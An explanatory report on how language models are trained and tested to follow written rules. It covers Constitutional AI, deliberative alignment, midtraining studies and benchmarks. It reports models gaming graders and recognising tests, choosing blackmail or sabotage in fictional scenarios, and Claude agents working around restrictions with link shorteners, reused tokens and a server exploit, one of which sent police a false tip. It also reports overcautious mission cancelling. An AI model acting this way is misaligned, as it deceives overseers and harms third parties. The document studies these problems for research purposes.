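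Some rules concern consequences that are unknown when the network chooses its output. Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, studied plans for simulated air strikes, in which crewed aircraft had to survive and keep enough fuel. No formula gives the chances of this in advance, so the researchers trained a model to estimate each plan's risk. A HardNet layer restricted the planning network to plans that this model accepted. The estimated share of missions that broke a limit stayed within the permitted 5% in every scenario, while the overall share for an unrestricted network was 44%. The layer could not reduce the risk to zero, however, because it relied on a learned estimate.

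None of these layers can guarantee compliance if no output satisfies all the limits. ShardNet can detect this situation but then returns no answer, so Chung and Kousik recommend having a backup controller.

An output that is guaranteed to follow the rule can still be wrong. In the first example, if the right answer was 0.1 and 0.9, changing 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.6 and 0.4 makes the output follow the rule, but it is still wrong. The best road-scene detector satisfied all 243 requirements on every prediction, but its accuracy score was only 31.8 out of 100.

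A network can also comply by doing as little as possible. The planning network studied by Bagci and colleagues could always cancel the mission, which never breaks a limit. They calculate that it takes at least 59 trials without a violation to show, with 95% confidence, that a plan breaks a limit at most 5% of the time. A network that avoids risky plans may never collect that evidence, so it keeps cancelling missions it could have flown safely. Its violation record is the same as that of a network that cancels only when no acceptable plan exists.

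## Do language models follow rules written in plain language?

Language models follow simple written instructions most of the time, and training on a written rule usually makes them follow it more often. But no training method guarantees compliance, and much of the evidence comes from studies that used another language model to judge compliance.

### Why a written rule has no formula

The output layers in the previous section compare numbers with limits. A sentence such as "do not give medical advice" gives them nothing to compare. Suppose, as an invented example, that the benefit office runs a chatbot under this rule. An applicant writes that she has felt dizzy since her husband went into hospital. She asks whether to halve her blood pressure tablets and whether she can claim for visiting him. The chatbot could say any of these things about the tablets:

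- "Half a tablet should be fine for a few days."
- "Many people find that the dizziness stops on a lower dose."
- "A pharmacist can tell you today whether the tablets are the cause."

The first reply breaks the rule. The second contains no instruction but would probably have the same effect. The third follows the rule, although it also mentions tablets and causes. A program that searched for "you should take" would miss the first two and block "you should take your appointment letter with you". The phrase list that scored answers in the medical triage study had the same weakness.

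The rule's scope is also unclear. If an applicant reports crushing chest pain, "call an ambulance" is literally medical advice, but few offices would want their chatbot to withhold it.

Developers therefore have people or a language model judge whether texts follow the rule, then train the model to imitate the approved texts or to earn higher scores. These judgements are only as accurate as the judge, whereas labels on synthetic cases are correct by construction when a program can compute the rule, as with the benefit's six criteria.

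### From a sentence to a training signal

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a method called Constitutional AI in 2022. It begins with a model correcting its own answers:

1. The model answers the applicant, perhaps with "half a tablet should be fine".
2. A prompt asks it how this answer breaks a stated principle, here the rule about medical advice.
3. The model rewrites the answer to remove the fault.
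4. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers.

Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principle better. From many such choices, developers train a preference model, which gives every answer a score $s$ so that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If the pharmacist reply scores 2 and the half-tablet reply scores 0.5, the predicted chance that the judge prefers the pharmacist reply is 0.82. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot's weights so high-scoring answers become more likely.

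A preference doesn't reveal which rule decided it. Developers can instead have a grader, usually another language model, check each answer against a list. For the dizzy applicant the items might be:

- The answer does not tell her to change her treatment.
- It directs her to someone qualified.
- It answers the question about claiming for visits.

The third item matters because a chatbot that replied "I can't help with that" to everyone would always satisfy the first. Suppose the model samples four answers, two of which satisfy three items each and two of which satisfy one each. The average is two, and training makes the two above-average answers more likely.

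OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, introduced deliberative alignment in 2024. It relies on the Model Spec, a public document that OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), the document has about 28,000 words, and OpenAI also uses it to guide human labellers. The training works roughly as follows:

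1. The model receives the question together with the relevant part of the specification, and reasons in writing before it answers.
2. A grader that also has the specification selects the best results.
3. Developers train the model on the question, the reasoning and the answer, but leave out the specification, so the model has to recall the rule itself.
4. Reinforcement learning continues with a grader that has the specification.

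In the example, the model might write in its reasoning that halving the tablets would change a treatment, that the rule forbids advising this, and that the question about the claim is still unanswered.

Finally, a model can learn a rule from documents. Language models write articles, manuals and stories based on the rule, and the model trains on this text as it does on ordinary text, by predicting the next token. For example, a document might explain why benefit offices refer questions about doses to pharmacists. Researchers call this synthetic document fine-tuning, and also call it alignment midtraining when it takes place between a model's initial training and its training as an assistant.

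### Which training carries over to new situations?

Nobody can write an example for every question an applicant might ask, so training has to work on questions it did not include. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) studied this with fictional scenarios in which an AI system can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The table gives the average share of harmful choices by Claude Sonnet 4 after different kinds of extra training.

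| Extra training | Tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model declines | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the model discussing its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical problem | 3 million | about 1% |

Every example in the second row shows the right behaviour in a situation very like the test, yet the effect was small. The researchers got the better examples in the third row by adding instructions about honesty and respect for rules while the model wrote its answers, then removing them before training.

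In the advice data, the user has the dilemma and the AI system only comments on it, so these data are less like the test. They worked as well as the largest set of scenarios, which contained about 28 times as much text. The model trained on them also behaved better in a broader automated audit. Training on scenarios like the test lowered the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in held-out audits.

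In the last and most important step of making the advice data, the model was given the relevant section of Anthropic's constitution, a document of principles for Claude, and rewrote each answer with it. Without this step, the share of harmful choices was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching reasons can work better than demonstrating actions alone. However, the rewriting may have improved the advice as well as the reasons, and this comparison does not separate their effects.

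Training on texts about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems also reduced blackmail, from 65% of tests to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. However, a 19% rate means the model had not learned a rule against blackmail.

A similar method failed at OpenAI. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding texts about well-behaved AI systems early in training improved a model's conduct, and that the improvement lasted through later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested documents from that study on a model similar to o4-mini. One copy of the model was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose well, another on the same number about systems that choose badly, and a third on neither.

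On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies scored in the expected order. On more realistic conversations, including a test of compliance with the Model Spec, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones mostly scored alike. When the copies worked as agents, carrying out tasks in several steps, the average scores of all three did not differ significantly.

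The two results do not contradict each other outright. OpenAI's documents were scenarios about AI systems in general and did not teach a specification. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, whereas Anthropic followed its documents with further training on good conduct.

#### A rule with seven clauses

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule much more like the one for the welfare benefit. In its invented world, a model assigns crews to trading voyages under a charter. A crew qualifies if its skill matches the voyage's difficulty, it has made fewer than three trips that week, and it has any specialty the voyage needs. Among qualified crews, the one with the fewest trips that year goes first, and further criteria break ties. Cost appears nowhere in the charter. A program can work out the right crew, so no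 model has to judge compliance.

The researchers first trained models on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then on 8,192 worked examples in which the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest. When the two choices later differed, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples changed to choose the cheapest crew even though the charter called for a different one, compliance fell to 13%.

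The near-miss experiments help explain the size of this effect. In the other 8,028 examples, both motives lead to the same crew, so only the 164 could show the model which motive to act on. Those 164 examples had more influence than a much larger collection of documents. In conversation, the two versions of the model still described and endorsed the charter about equally, so asking a model about its rules would not have revealed the difference.

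In a second experiment, the researchers demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. Models learned these five fully, with or without the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 19% of the time without the documents and 53% with them. For a smaller model, the figures were 26% and 37%. The gain shrank when the researchers removed demonstrations of these two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. In another test, which used an invented programming language, models followed the undemonstrated rules less and less as they were trained further on the others.

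Most of these results come from a single training run per setting, in simple fictional worlds. They still suggest why Anthropic's results look better. Ordinary text already treats blackmail as wrong, so a reminder is enough, but it doesn't support an arbitrary clause about who sails first. The benefit's 50-mile limit is equally arbitrary, so an office that wants its chatbot to apply it should give the chatbot examples of applying that limit and every other criterion.

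Reinforcement learning may help general good conduct extend to more situations. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, trained models on realistic scenarios that reward beneficial traits. The models scored better on dozens of tests, including some on subjects outside the training, and the gains held when users pressured them. These are broad traits, so the result does not show that a model would learn one office's rule equally well.

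### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader approves. Suppose the chatbot's grader detects direct instructions but misses hints such as "many people find that the dizziness stops on a lower dose". A model that has learned the rule avoids both, while one that has learned to get the grader's approval avoids only the instructions. As long as the grader makes no mistakes, the two models behave identically, so the grader's approval is a shortcut, like the colour of the form.

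Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell such models apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it has learned about the grader's preferences. Their test has four steps:

1. Write two sets of documents. In one, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
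2. Train one copy of the model on each set.
3. Give both copies a coding task that they can complete only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor.
4. Compare how often each copy breaks the promise.

They put the preferences into training documents because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote the code the user would like.

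The researchers ran the test on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. An early version broke the promise in 40% of cases when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and in 24% when they described one that rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

A wider set of 14 coding tests used harmless preferences, such as for one way of writing a loop over another. Later versions also generally chose what the grader preferred more often in these tests. When the documents described a conflict between the preferences of users and the company's leadership, and didn't mention the grader, the models' choices changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become more responsive to documents of any kind.

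Deliberately rewarding cheating had a stronger effect. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights are public, and 86 in a version of it trained to cheat on coding tests.

The o3 versions received no safety training, so the figures do not describe the model that OpenAI released. They do show a risk in any method that depends on a grader, including deliberative alignment. Adding more training cases only partly reduces this risk. As long as the model correctly predicts the grader's judgments, it also gets full marks on the new cases, so training does not push it to change.

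### Classifiers that read the policy at the time of use

An office can also check the chatbot's answers with a separate model that reads the rule at each check. In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard for this purpose, in versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion weights. The office supplies its written policy and the text to check, and the classifier reasons about them and returns a label. To allow first-aid instructions, the office would edit the policy, and the next check would use the new wording. With the training methods above, it would have to prepare new examples or documents and train the chatbot again.

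OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach when developers have too few examples to train a classifier for each risk, when the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, or when a good explanation matters more than speed. OpenAI advises against using gpt-oss-safeguard as the chatbot, and its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the original gpt-oss models for talking to users.

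According to TechInformed, the classifiers outperformed both the original gpt-oss models and the much more general GPT-5 Thinking on OpenAI's internal test of accuracy across several policies. Classifiers trained on large sets of labelled examples can still do better on some complex risks. OpenAI's test doesn't measure how well the model would apply the benefit office's own wording, so the office would need its own test set to find out, with pairs such as the pharmacist reply and the hint about lower doses.

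The classifier only labels text, so the office must add code that blocks any answer the classifier flags. This amounts to an override rule with a learned condition. The code can guarantee that no flagged answer reaches an applicant, but it can't guarantee that the classifier flags every piece of medical advice.

### Instructions that a program can check

Some written instructions can be expressed as formulas. IFEval, a test from 2023, uses instructions like "Answer in at least 400 words" and "do not use commas", and a program checks whether the model complied. This removes doubts about the grading, but the test is now too easy to distinguish good models from one another. The highest score that LLM Reference listed in November 2026 was 96.8%, and a model with only 1.7 billion weights scored 96.7%.

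IFBench uses 58 less familiar kinds of constraint to test whether models can follow instructions unlike those they were trained on. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench*, a model passes a prompt only if it satisfies every constraint in it, and scoring can be strict or more lenient. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* puts Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each.

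The best models therefore fail about one prompt in six on IFBench and one in thirty on IFEval. The two tests differ in difficulty, but the gap would also be expected if models had partly learned the familiar kinds of instruction instead of learning to follow instructions in general. Ai2, the research institute behind IFBench, quotes a member of the Artificial Analysis team as saying that most tests in the company's index stop being informative within about six months. IFBench has lasted longer, and new leading models still don't always score well on it.

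These scores say little about the medical rule. A reply of 400 words without commas can recommend any dose at all.

### Tests against the makers' own specifications

Researchers usually use a language model to judge whether answers follow rules about content. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue that a company's model should at least satisfy the company's own published rules when the company's own model is the judge. They wrote 20 prompts for each statement in three sets of rules, collected answers and had the judge mark each as compliant or not. Anthropic's model complied in 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%.

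The figure for Google deserves little weight because the rules came from a 2022 paper on Sparrow, a research chatbot, rather than from a specification for the Gemini models tested. None of the percentages estimates how often a model breaks rules in everyday use, since the researchers picked prompts that would produce a mix of good and bad answers. The comparison between statements is more informative. GPT-4.1, then OpenAI's main model, did worse than its average on "regulated advice", the part of the Model Spec that covers medical questions.

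In March 2026, OpenAI published its own test, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which uses 596 short conversations to cover 225 points in the Model Spec. Each conversation has a short guide explaining what compliance would mean. GPT-5 Thinking reads the specification, the guide and the model's answer, and marks the answer from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the answer counts as compliant if the median mark is at least 6.

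| Model | Compliant answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Newer models generally did better, partly because the specification has changed since the older ones were trained. The model that acted as the judge also scored highest. This could be because it reads the rules the same way when answering and judging, although its two-point lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking amounts to only about 12 conversations. As a safeguard, people labelled invented answers to each prompt and checked whether the guides led to the same verdicts.

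Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test gives rare and common situations the same weight. The conversations are also simple and involve no attempt to trick the model. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* describes a harder audit. It splits Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197, and tests models in long conversations designed to make them violate those statements.

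All such results include the judge's mistakes. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested judge models by having them rank several answers to one instruction, and found "significant deficiencies" in current ones. If a developer uses the same kind of judge to train and test a model, the test can miss faults in the model's behaviour that the judge's errors caused during training.

### When rules accumulate or conflict

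Several easy rules can be hard to follow together. If a model follows each of $n$ rules with probability $p$ and its mistakes are independent, it follows all of them with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.95$, this is 74% for six rules and 36% for twenty. These figures are only a rough guide, because real mistakes are unlikely to be independent and many rules don't apply to a given question. But they explain why a test like IFBench, which requires a response to meet every constraint, gives lower scores than one that counts constraints separately.

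When rules conflict, one has to take priority. The Model Spec ranks instructions by their source, placing those of an application's developer above those of its user. In one of Guo and Wolfe's conversations, the developer has told the model to reply with only a single haiku, and the user asks for three to choose from, so the only compliant reply is one haiku.

A ranking of sources doesn't help when two conflicting principles come from the same document. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 questions in which such principles conflict. They found thousands of direct contradictions or ambiguities in the specifications, and models from different companies prioritized different principles. The benefit office would have the same problem if its rules were "be as helpful as possible" and "do not give medical advice", because a judge could find that any answer the chatbot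 gave the dizzy applicant broke one of them.

Instructions can conflict even within a single paragraph. Under one statement in the Model Spec, the assistant had to try to prevent imminent harm, but also offer only generic advice and acknowledge its lack of expertise. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, several models explained how to perform CPR in an emergency, and the judges marked them as non-compliant. The researchers thought the models had done the right thing and blamed the statement's wording. A low score can therefore mean that the model ignored the rule, that the judge read it too literally, or that the rule's authors did not write what they meant.

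Following a rule can also mean giving up another advantage, such as saving money. In the experiment with trading crews, models trained only on the charter and the neutral examples kept choosing the charter's crew even as it became more expensive. After training on the 164 contrary examples, compliance dropped sharply as the price rose. A test in which following the rule cost little would have overestimated how reliably those models followed it.

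### Working around a restriction

The tests above mostly concern text. Models that act as agents, with access to websites and other software, can also break rules through their actions. Benchmarks for agents often combine ability and compliance in one score. For example, one test from Artificial Analysis counts the objectives an agent completes without violating a guardrail, so a low score could mean that the agent broke rules or that it couldn't complete the objectives.

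Reports from actual use give a different view. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), released in October, describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting at data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages

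In most of the cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) mentions that Claude reused access tokens. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the security incidents it had disclosed earlier in the year.

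A fixed check that looks only at a link's address can let a shortened link through, because the shortened link leads to the same page under a different address.

A list of rules can leave a gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which concerned an unsolved murder and had a police form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying anything or making destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions".

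The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, but the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

A checker that went through the listed prohibitions one by one might have found no violation, except perhaps under "destructive", but anyone who understood the list's purpose would have known that it ruled out lying to the police. The CPR case was the opposite, because the answer there served the rule's purpose but violated its literal wording. Adding items would close particular gaps, but people can list only the situations they think of. This is one argument for teaching the reasons behind rules, as Kutasov and colleagues propose. However, Anthropic had applied those methods to its production models from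 Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, and such incidents still occurred in its tests in 2026.

The report gives examples but not the number of tasks that ended without trouble, so it provides no compliance rate. Published evaluations do not fill this gap. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* points out that OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.3 Codex, a programming model, discusses actions that destroy data but does not clearly assess whether the model stays within its agreed authority, for instance by pausing to ask for approval. When Anthropic published its report, it said it had switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably detects such behaviour.
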